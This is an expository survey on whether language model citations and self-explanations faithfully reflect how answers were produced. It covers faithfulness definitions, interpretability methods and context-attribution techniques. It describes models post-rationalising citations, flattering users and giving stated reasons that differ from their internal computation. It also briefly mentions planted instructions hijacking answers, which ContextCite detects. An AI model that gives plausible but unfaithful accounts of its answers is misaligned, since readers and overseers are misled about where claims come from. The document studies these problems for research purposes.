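# Faithfulness of language model citations and self-explanations compared with evidence from inside the model

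## Citations, self-explanations and evidence from inside the model

A language model is a program that writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Many chat assistants and AI search tools attach sources to their answers so that readers can look up where a claim comes from. Models can also explain themselves in words, before or after they answer. Researchers can investigate where an answer came from in another way, by examining and altering the numbers that the model computes while producing it. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, and evidence about which internal parts of the model cause an output is called mechanistic evidence. Gathering it requires access to the model's internals and a good deal of expert labour, whereas a citation comes with the answer and requires no extra work from the reader. Whether citations can replace internal inspection depends on what the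 reader wants to know.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) includes a prompt for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The prompt starts with instructions to cite the document if the model uses it, and to answer from its own knowledge, without a citation, if the document is irrelevant. It then gives one document, the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", followed by a question asking for the capital of Uganda. A model that follows the instructions answers "Kampala" followed by a bracketed 1.

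A reader may want to know whether the document supports this answer, whether the answer came from the document, and how the model computed it. Anyone can answer the first question by reading the document. The second is much harder, because the same fact must occur many times in the model's training text, and the model would probably answer "Kampala" without the document. The third question is about which parts of the model produced the name and which added the bracketed 1.

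Whether a cited document only supports an answer or is also its source can matter a great deal. Van Dort and Heuss describe a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from its training and then cites a document that happens to confirm it. The citation passes any check of its content and looks the same as it would if the system had used the document. But if the hospital later revises the document, a system that used it should change its answer, while one that relied on its training may not.

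### Retrieved documents and stored knowledge

Answering questions with documents in the prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), after *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020). In their system, a retriever searched 21 million 100-word chunks of Wikipedia for passages relevant to the question. A generator, a language model with 400 million parameters, wrote the answer with those passages in its input. Developers could inspect or replace the Wikipedia index without retraining anything, but they could not do the same for the model's parametric knowledge, the knowledge stored in its weights (the numbers that training sets).

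The early system of Lewis and colleagues drew on both retrieved passages and knowledge stored in the model. On Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions, it answered 11.8% correctly in the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that could only copy from its passages would have scored zero on these. In another example, the model wrote a sentence naming two Hemingway novels. One retrieved document had a high weight when the model produced the word "Sun", but its weight fell back to the level of the others for the rest of *The Sun Also Rises*. When the researchers gave the generator only the words "The Sun", with no documents, it completed the title. The start of a title may therefore come from a document and the rest from the model's stored knowledge.

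### Explanations that the model writes

A self-explanation is any account of an answer that the model itself writes. One form is a citation. Another is a reason given after the answer. For example, a model asked why it answered "Kampala" might reply that the document names Kampala as the capital. The third is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which the model writes before its final answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) treats citations as a special class of self-explanation if the model writes them along with its answer.

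A reasoning trace comes before the answer and can therefore help cause it, while a reason stated afterwards cannot. A citation marker usually comes after the words it is attached to, so it cannot have caused them either, though the cited document may have.

Some systems add citations after the model has finished its answer, using a separate search for documents that fit. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, which seems right as a judgement on the procedure. The search might happen to return a document that was in the prompt and shaped the answer, but nothing in the procedure ensures this.

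*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt the self-explanations that a model writes along with its answer. It argues that models have no access to the process that generates their outputs, and that asking for an explanation may itself change the decision. Models also tend to flatter their users and make things up, which can produce a coherent rationale for an answer that had different causes. These arguments do not show that any given explanation is false, but researchers have found cases in which a model's stated reasons differ from traces of its internal computation.

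### Faithful and plausible

The standard terms for this problem come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output. An explanation can easily have one property without the other. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's real reasoning.

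They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need one. Checking whether explanations make users better at their work does not help either. Suppose a system explains its answers by highlighting random content words in the input when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and will do better, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided.

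Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and anyone who looks hard enough can find an input on which it fails. They add that methods said to show a model's workings directly must pass the same tests as any other explanation. They had in mind attention maps, which show how strongly a model weights each word of its input. Some researchers had accepted these maps as explanations without further proof.

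### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues applied these ideas to citations. Let *s* be a statement in the answer and *A* the set of documents that the system retrieved and placed in the prompt. A citation that links *s* to a document *a* is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- *a* belongs to *A*;
- *a* supports *s*;
- *a* causally influenced *s*.

A citation to a document that does not exist is neither correct nor faithful. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the claim, which is what most evaluations of RAG systems measure. To be faithful, a citation must also point to a document that causally influenced the model's answer.

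Wallat and colleagues give the example of the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One document contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and another praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document about the capital. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from that document. But the model may have answered from its parametric knowledge and then attached a document that matched, which they call post-rationalisation. The output is identical in both cases, so post-rationalisation is visible only when it produces a wrong citation, such as when the model cites the nightlife document merely because it contains the word "Berlin".

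A model might misread a document, base a false statement on it and cite it. The citation accurately reports where the statement came from, but under the definition it is not faithful, because the document does not support the statement. For Jacovi and Goldberg, by contrast, an explanation of a wrong answer can be faithful. "Faithful citation" is thus a narrower term than "faithful explanation", and a low rate of faithful citations could reflect misreading as well as post-rationalisation.

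Most of the difficulty is in establishing that a document causally affected the answer. Suppose a researcher deletes the document about the capital and the model still answers "Berlin". The document may never have mattered, or the model may have used it originally and switched to parametric knowledge once it was gone. To allow for the second case, Wallat and colleagues require that altering the relevant information in a faithfully cited document changes either the statement or the process that produced it, for instance because the model now relies on memory. If only the process changes, researchers can't detect this from the text.

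Faithfulness cannot be observed from a single output, but a researcher who changes a document and sees the answer change with it has learned something about causes. Van Dort and Heuss's conclusion that faithfulness is not observable from inputs and outputs alone is therefore too strong if it means that such experiments have no value. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) reports that these experiments detected post-rationalisation in roughly one in seven citations on Wikipedia-based questions. They are weakest when the document and the model's memory agree, as they usually do for well-known facts.

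### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and feed-forward blocks, also called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then combines information from them according to those weights. MLPs work on each position separately. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they often transform information and retrieve stored facts.

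Each component adds its output to the vector that is already there. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector at a given position changes from one layer to the next like this:

*vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output*

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and position. Because the contributions are added together, researchers can ask what a single head or MLP contributed, and remove it.

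At the last position the model converts the final vector into one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities by this rule:

*probability of a token = exp(its logit) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens*

The system then selects a token, often the most probable one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits. If one token's logit is 2 higher than another's, that token is about 7.4 times as probable. Van Dort and Heuss measure how strongly a model leans towards citing by subtracting the logit of the full stop from that of the opening square bracket at the point where a citation could begin.

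In the Uganda example, the document can affect the position where the model outputs "Kampala" only through attention. Even so, the attention weights would not establish where the answer came from. Recalling the capital from memory also requires attention, to carry "Uganda" forward from the question, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance. Attention also complicates the claim that models have no access to their own processes. While a model writes an explanation, its attention heads can read activations from the positions where it wrote the answer. Some information about the earlier computation is therefore available, but experiments are needed to determine whether the explanation uses it.

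### Activation patching

Researchers can study what an internal component does by removing it, for example by setting its output to zero. This method, called ablation, is imprecise because the output may carry several kinds of information at once. Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with the saved version. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that MLP carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The researcher repeats this for every layer. The method does not detect components that respond only to what the prompts share,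 such as the English language, and its results hold only for prompts of the kind compared.

For citations, the "clean" prompt contains the relevant document and the "corrupted" prompt an irrelevant one. Van Dort and Heuss score each patch by how much of the gap between the two runs it closes:

*score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)*

Each term is the logit difference between the opening bracket and the full stop. When a clean activation is patched into the corrupted run, a score of 0 means that it changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the tendency to cite. Patching in this direction tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. The two tests can give sharply different results. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if either of two components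 can do a job alone, breaking one of them has no effect. A researcher who tries only that will miss both components, because each has a backup that hides its role, as in the Berlin problem.

### Probing, and information that the model does not use

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property. A researcher could collect activations from thousands of prompts, label each prompt by whether its document contained the answer, and test whether a probe can predict the labels. Researchers often report the result as an AUROC, which measures how well a score separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

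A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this as a main limitation of the method. Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which a property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activations and found that some properties that probes had recovered very well mattered little to the model's predictions. However, Barez and colleagues note that an unchanged output after such a removal may mean only that the model holds the same information in a second form.

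The distinction is especially important for citations because the document is part of the prompt, so traces of it will be in the activations whether or not the answer depends on them. A probe that detects the document's "Kampala" at the point where the model answers shows that the name was available there. To show that the answer came from it, a researcher has to alter that information and see whether the answer changes.

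## What cited sources let a reader check

Most people who read a cited answer want to know whether a claim is true. A supporting passage can be enough for that, and they may not need to know what caused the model to make the claim. What they can learn from the passage depends partly on how the system came to cite it.

### How systems produce citations

One way to produce a cited answer is to write it first and find sources afterwards. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the ALCE benchmark for cited answers, tested this method with ChatGPT. The model answered from memory, and a separate retrieval program then attached the closest passage it found to each sentence. On ambiguous factual questions, these answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, compared with 40.4% when ChatGPT had passages in its prompt. But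 the attached passages fully supported only 26.7% of the sentences, compared with 73.6% when the model had read the passages and cited them itself.

The model had not seen the passages when it wrote, so citations added in this way cannot show how it reached its answer.

When ChatGPT cited passages itself, it had no special training for the task, only a prompt with five passages, an instruction to cite them and two examples. Other researchers have trained models to cite. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model that backed each answer with a word-for-word quote from a web page. Human raters judged whether an answer was a reasonable reply and whether the quote was enough to show it was true. The researchers fine-tuned the model on answers the raters approved, then used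 reinforcement learning to push it towards answers raters would prefer. On a set of real user questions, 80% of its answers met both standards.

GopherCite writes its answer before its quote, so the probability of the pair factors like this:

*P(answer, quote | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quote | answer, question, documents)*

The documents can influence the answer, but the model chooses the quote after writing the answer. Training rewarded quotes that supported the answer, regardless of what had led the model to it. Menick and colleagues write that they make no attempt to guarantee that the quotes are faithful.

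### Scoring citations

Researchers often score citations with a natural language inference (NLI) model. It reads two texts and outputs 1 if the first entails the second, meaning that a reader could conclude the second from the first alone, and 0 otherwise. ALCE, the most reused benchmark that the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found in this field, computes two scores from these outputs:

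- Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages, taken together, entail. A statement without a citation scores 0.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant. A citation scores 0 if its passage does not entail the statement alone and the other cited passages entail it without help. It also scores 0 if the statement's recall is 0.

Suppose that passage 1 reads "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", passage 2 "Kampala lies near Lake Victoria" and passage 3 "Kampala has a lively music scene". A model writes three statements:

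| Statement | Passages cited | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kampala is the capital of Uganda and lies near Lake Victoria. | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| It has been the capital since 1962. | none | 0 | – |
| Lake Victoria is the largest lake in Africa. | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Recall is 1/3 and precision is 2/4. The last statement is true, but passage 2 does not contain it. If the model had cited only passage 1 for the first statement, that citation would also have scored 0, even though passage 1 supports half of the statement. Neither score depends on how the model wrote the answer, so a passage the model ignored can score perfectly.

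In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) object that this kind of scoring looks only at the cited passages. It gives full marks to a science-fiction script cited for the concept of inertia, even if the system also retrieved a physics textbook. It also penalises statements that have no citable source. Some repeat the user's question, and others follow from earlier sentences, such as a calculation of the calories in an Oreo without its filling. Others come from the model's parametric knowledge, such as the formula of phenol when the retrieved text mentions only its molar mass.

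Human annotators sorted the statements in 1,200 answers by where they came from. They attributed 87.0% to the retrieved passages, 9.3% to earlier parts of the answer, 3.1% to knowledge stored in the model's parameters and 0.6% to the user's question. Annotators could only compare texts, so they would count a fact the model remembered as retrieved if it also appeared in a passage. The 3.1% therefore doesn't estimate how often models answer from memory.

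Xu and colleagues also built an automatic scorer that uses all the retrieved passages and skips statements with no citable source. Its scores for whole answers correlated at 0.67 with human ratings, compared with 0.22 for NLI-based recall. Part of that lead is expected because the scorer used the same guidelines as the annotators.

### How accurate citations are

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents, which search the web many times and then write a report with citations. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of citations led to a page on the right topic. A judge model then checked whether the cited page supported the facts in the sentence. The share that passed ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.4 at 48%.

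The test was strict, failing a sentence if the cited page contradicted it, did not mention the fact or left the judge uncertain. It also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so some failures may involve sentences that the citation was never meant to cover. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other benchmarks with different results. In one, accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

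When Onweller and colleagues let models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The links still generally worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who only glanced at the linked page would notice nothing wrong.

Models are also better at naming the right document than at quoting the right passage from it. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) asked two small open models to give a document and an exact quote for every claim. They scored each with F1, which combines precision and recall into a score out of 100. On biomedical questions with five documents each, Qwen3-8B scored 58 for documents and 6 for quotes, while Gemma-3-12B scored 37 for documents and 29 for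 quotes.

Some of this gap comes from the task. The model has far fewer documents than possible quotes to choose from, and a slightly misquoted passage loses marks even if the model found the right place. When the researchers matched near-misses to the closest real text and let the model retry failed outputs, Qwen's quote score rose from 13 to 62 on general-knowledge questions but reached only 24 on biomedical ones. Larger models may do better, but the gap matters to anyone checking a claim, because a correct citation to a long document can still leave the reader to search for the relevant sentence.

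### The case for checking instead of explaining

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the best argument that a reader needs nothing more than a citation that leads straight to a supporting sentence. They argue that an explanation helps people make decisions with an AI system's advice only as far as it lets them verify that advice. In one of their examples, the system says that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Anyone can confirm the answer by following the path, without solving the maze or knowing how the system found it. A broken path does not prove that the maze has no way out, and likewise a claim may be true even if the cited passage fails to support it.

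Fok and Weld support this with 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, a person with an AI system did better than either alone and the explanation clearly contributed. The explanation let people verify the answer in all five of these cases and in none of the other 24. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were known.

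One argument is that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards with slower reasoning. The justification does not describe how they found the answer, but it can still help someone else check it. By this argument, a post-rationalised citation is as good as a faithful one if the passage supports the claim.

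Readers can check citations without access to the model's internals or training in interpretability. Onweller and colleagues could test closed commercial models because they needed only the reports and the linked pages. Checking may take other expertise, though. Wallat and colleagues point out that documents in law and medicine can be hard to interpret.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) takes a position close to Fok and Weld's, arguing that designers should build research agents so that every key claim links to specific evidence and checking takes little effort. Neither paper presents citations as a replacement for all other explanations. Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help developers debug a system or predict how well it will generalise.

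### Whether readers check

The argument depends on readers verifying claims, and most of the time they do not. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate how far they trusted each answer. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, and others got citations to pages picked at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

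Participants checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had any. They gave lower ratings to answers they had checked, which could mean that checking revealed problems or that people checked what they already doubted. Even the relevant cited pages came from a web search run after the chatbot had answered, so the extra trust in answers with citations had nothing to do with where the answers came from.

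*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a preregistered experiment on a representative US sample, found that links and citations raised trust even when they were wrong or invented. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) includes a user study in which people clicked on about 12% of ChatGPT's references and hovered over about 22%, yet were mostly satisfied with the answers. Some participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) checked a chatbot's claim by asking the same chatbot.

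People describe their own checking habits more generously. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and 94.7% said they verified answers sometimes but not always. One person they interviewed admitted to skipping the sources when in a rush. The effect of citations on trust may also be small. In the researchers' experiment with 5,151 people, indicators of confidence and sources changed first impressions of a chatbot only slightly, and the effect vanished once participants learned whether its answer was right.

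This means that a citation can make a false claim more convincing to anyone who doesn't open it. That does not contradict Fok and Weld, who claim only that verification helps those who do it. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on an AI system, though they still relied on it too much.

### Support and cause

How much a reader can check depends on the task. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution links a statement to a source that supports it, while contributive attribution links it to a source that helped cause it. The paper applies the second term to training data, where a document contributed to an answer if a model trained without it would have given an answer with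 a different meaning. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A web page in its training data contributed if, without that page, the model would have said "at least 3,000 kilometres". The page did not contribute if the model would have said "3,475,000 metres", which means the same as the original answer.

The distinction also applies to documents in the prompt. A faithful citation must be both corroborative, meaning that the document supports the sentence, and contributive, meaning that the document influenced the model's output. Worledge and colleagues note that a corroborative attribution does not depend on the model. The same source would support the same sentence equally well if a different model had produced it.

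This independence is harmless when checking a fact, which Worledge and colleagues class as a corroborative task. They assume that the sources are current, trustworthy and consistent with one another. Without that assumption, a real quote can support a false answer, and GopherCite sometimes found such quotes on questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. A reader who doubts the source needs a better one, and knowing how the model computed its answer would not help.

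**Weighing conflicting documents** is harder to check. Suppose a system retrieves an old guideline that sets a drug's maximum dose at 40 mg and a new one that sets it at 20 mg. If the model answers "40 mg" and cites the old guideline, its citation recall and precision are both perfect. A reader who opens the source will find the number and have no reason to suspect a conflict. Xu and colleagues note that commercial search tools such as Perplexity show only the sources they cite. Showing everything the system retrieved would fix much of this, as would having agents point out contradictions, which *From Fluent to Verifiable* proposes. The reader could then choose between the guidelines without knowing why the model preferred one.

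A reader needs more than one answer to find a hidden bias, because every citation may be correct even if the selection is skewed. In the biomedical test by Yeginbergen and colleagues, counting the citations showed that 81.8% went to the first two of the five documents.

Readers cannot detect some other biases from the citations that a model writes. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims with a real citation, an invented one or none. Adding an invented citation to a true claim raised the rate of false responses by 3 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. The prestige of the journal and the apparent origin of the author's name made almost no difference. The researchers found this by comparing outputs across thousands of prompts, so detecting a bias that is not visible in citations does not necessarily require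 looking inside the model. Supporting sources cannot be used to trace such a bias to particular training documents, which is a contributive task.

Corroboration is least useful for predicting behaviour on new inputs. A correct citation doesn't show whether the answer would change if someone revised the document, as in van Dort and Heuss's hospital example. To predict that, a researcher needs to know how much the answer depended on the document.

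## Measuring how much each document influenced an answer

Researchers estimate how much each document influenced an answer by changing the documents in the prompt, examining the model's internal computation, or both. They call this task context attribution. Each method scores how much each part of the prompt influenced the answer, and the parts can be documents, sentences or words. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) note in *ContextCite* that these scores measure influence rather than support, so a sentence that the model misread should score highly, and a document that states the answer should score close to zero if the model relied on parametric knowledge.

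### Removing one document at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out. A researcher takes the answer that the model has already given, deletes one document from the prompt and measures how much less probable the same answer becomes. If *R* is the answer, *C* the set of documents and *Q* the question, then:

*score of document i = log P(R | C, Q) − log P(R | C without i, Q)*

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. To measure a document's influence, the researcher gives the model its original answer, rather than having it write a new one, and records the probabilities with and without the document in the prompt. Suppose the answer "Berlin" has a probability of 0.9 with the document about Germany's capital and 0.3 without it. The document's score is the natural log of the ratio, log 3, or about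 1.1. The model might still answer "Berlin" without the document, so a researcher who compared only the text of the answers could miss this effect.

Leave-one-out takes one run of the model per document, or per sentence for finer scores. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate all the scores at once, using a number of runs that depends on the required accuracy but not on the length of the prompt. Each run must also compute derivatives. The accuracy guarantee holds only if the model is "stable", meaning roughly that the effects of suppressing many tokens together shrink quickly as the combinations get larger. They checked this on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model.

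Some systems return only text, with no probabilities. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, dealt with this by having the model write a new answer after each deletion and comparing it with the original:

*influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the set of cited documents*

Both changes range from 0 (no difference) to 1 (nothing in common). In their worked example, Qwen2.5-3B received ten documents and a question about whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered that both were American and cited the two documents the benchmark lists as evidence. Only one of these passed the threshold for influence, along with seven documents the model had not cited.

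Much of this apparently large gap between citation and influence comes from the scoring. The threshold for counting a document as influential was the median of the ten scores, so about half the documents would normally pass regardless of how much they mattered. The mean score was 0.97. Since no score can exceed 1, none of the ten can have been below about 0.65, including the score of the cited document that ProvenAI labelled a "hallucinated citation". Deleting almost any document seems to have changed the output, perhaps more because a small model changes its wording easily than because it used those documents. These scores also come from a single example, because Faizan and Alharthi switched the deletions off when they ran all 7,405 questions.

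### Removing random subsets

ContextCite deletes many sentences at once and works out afterwards which of them mattered. It has five steps:

1. Split the documents into *d* sentences and keep the model's original answer.
2. Choose a random subset of the sentences, with each one having an even chance of inclusion, and compute the probability *p* of the original answer when the prompt contains only that subset. Repeat this, for example, 32 times.
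3. Convert each probability to a logit, *log(p / (1 − p))*.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from the sentences present: *logit ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d*, where *vᵢ* is 1 if the subset contains sentence *i* and 0 if not.
5. Read the weight *wᵢ* as the score of sentence *i*.

The third step uses logits because a logit, like a sum of weights, can take any value, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. For the fourth step, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use LASSO, a form of regression that minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero.

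In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite used 32 subsets of the sentences. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 measurements. LASSO can come close if only a few sentences matter, because the number of measurements it needs grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences but only with the logarithm of the total. Two sentences accounted for most of the Antarctica answer, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each, so a linear formula fits that case well.

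Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the answer's probability fell. On two question-answering datasets and one news summarization dataset, ContextCite with 32 subsets matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. Attention weights did nearly as well for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini, another small model. In more than 95% of cases where a planted instruction had hijacked the answer, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential sentence. ContextCite needs 32 extra runs of the model, but these can be done in parallel and reused for every statement in the answer.

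Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, object that this kind of evaluation favours methods based on removal, because the test itself works by removal. The objection is fair when these methods are compared with ones based on attention or gradients. It matters less if the question is only how the answer would change if a document were removed.

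ContextCite also keeps the original answer fixed, so it can miss a document's indirect influence through earlier parts of the answer. Suppose an answer states that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. Deleting the document's sentence about his birth year hardly changes how likely the model is to produce the second statement, because "1990" still appears earlier in the answer. Leave-one-out has the same problem when a researcher scores statements separately.

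### Tracing the shift back to particular words

Leave-one-out and ContextCite change the model's input and measure the probability of its output, without using its internals. MIRAGE, introduced by Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also computes gradients through the model, so it requires access to the weights.

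It first looks for the words in the answer that depend on the documents. For the *i*-th token of the answer, let *P* be the model's distribution over possible next tokens with the documents in the prompt, and let *P₀* be the distribution without them. MIRAGE measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

*mᵢ = KL(P ‖ P₀) = sum over tokens t of P(t) × log(P(t) / P₀(t))*

A token's score is 0 if the documents make no difference to the model's prediction, and it grows as the distributions with and without the documents diverge. In its simplest version, MIRAGE keeps the tokens whose score is at least one standard deviation above the average for the answer.

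For each token *yᵢ* that it keeps, MIRAGE finds the token *yᵢ′* that the model would have chosen at that point without the documents. It then scores every token *j* in the documents by

*aᵢⱼ = ‖ gradient of (p(yᵢ) − p(yᵢ′)) with respect to xⱼ ‖*

where *xⱼ* is the embedding of the document token, the vector with which the model represents it at the input. The model computes both probabilities with the documents present. The gradient indicates how fast the gap between them would change if *xⱼ* changed slightly, and the bars denote its length. In one of Qi and colleagues' illustrations, the word "few" in a document helps to produce "smaller" where the model would otherwise have written "PC". MIRAGE keeps the highest-scoring document tokens, such as the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them.

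In 2024, Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with self-citation, which prompts the model to add its own citations. They used two open models with 7 billion parameters and ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Both methods attributed the same answers. MIRAGE's citations scored a higher F1 than self-citation, at 45.6 against 30.6 for Zephyr and 27.6 against 26.0 for LLaMA 2. For LLaMA 2, however, MIRAGE's precision was much lower, at 26.2 against 37.9. Neither model had been specially trained to cite. With self-citation, they left more than half of their sentences uncited, and each uncited sentence scores zero, so a modern system that cites reliably would be much harder to beat.

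An NLI model assigned these F1 scores, so they measure whether documents support the answer, regardless of how Zephyr wrote it. If Zephyr writes a sentence from memory and Document 2 happens to state the same fact, a method scores higher for citing Document 2 than for correctly reporting that no document influenced the sentence. If Zephyr misreads Document 4, a method that traces the error to that document also loses points. The F1 scores therefore show that MIRAGE was good at finding supporting documents. Qi and colleagues claim little more than this and describe their figures as a measure of plausibility.

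The paper's argument for MIRAGE's faithfulness relies on examples where the methods disagree. In one, the question is how the bar code in a library book sets off the alarm when nobody has checked the book out. Zephyr's answer includes the sentence "False alarms can be prevented by entering the code on the keypad" and cites Document 3. According to that document, someone who sets off a security system by accident can stop the siren by entering a code. The NLI model also classified Document 3 as supporting the sentence. MIRAGE did not attribute the sentence to any document.

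Qi and colleagues judge MIRAGE to be correct because Document 3 is about stopping an alarm, not preventing one. That bears on whether the document supports the sentence, but it could have influenced the sentence without supporting it. A model that had misread Document 3 might well produce this sentence, including the code and the keypad. MIRAGE may have returned nothing because the sentence's tokens fell below a cut-off that depends on the rest of the answer. When Zephyr answered again with a different random seed, it wrote that a person can cancel the alarm by entering a password at the keypad, and MIRAGE attributed that version to Document 3. A more direct test of influence would be to delete Document 3 and recompute the probability of the original sentence. If the document does not support the claim, the citation is unfaithful under Wallat and colleagues' definition whether or not the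 document influenced the sentence, but it is post-rationalised only if there was no influence.

### Which components respond to a document

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, combine leave-one-out with a look inside the model. Their method, ARC-JSD, removes one sentence at a time and compares the model's whole next-token distribution before and after, at every position in the answer. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetrical relative of KL divergence that never exceeds 1 bit:

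*JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M is the average of P and Q*

*score of sentence i = sum over answer tokens of JSD(distribution with all sentences, distribution without sentence i)*

When asked how many wings a mosquito has, a small Qwen model answered "A mosquito has two wings". ARC-JSD identified the sentence in the text that mentions a pair of wings, and the word "two" contributed more to the score than any other word in the answer.

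On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, ARC-JSD was on average about 10.7% more accurate than ContextCite, MIRAGE and another method at finding the sentence that the dataset marks as evidence for the answer. It was also up to three times faster, but it loses some of this advantage with long texts because it needs one run per sentence, while ContextCite can stop at 32 runs. The comparison has a milder form of MIRAGE's problem with NLI, because an accurate influence score would look wrong if the model ignored the marked sentence and answered from memory.

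Li and colleagues then ran the model with and without the top-scoring sentence and compared the output of each attention head and MLP using the logit lens. This method converts a vector from the middle of the model into token probabilities as if it came from the final layer. The attention heads that responded most were mainly in the higher layers, and the MLPs in the middle and higher layers. This may partly reflect the logit lens, which captures what a component adds directly to the prediction, so a head in an early layer could score low even if it passes essential information to later layers.

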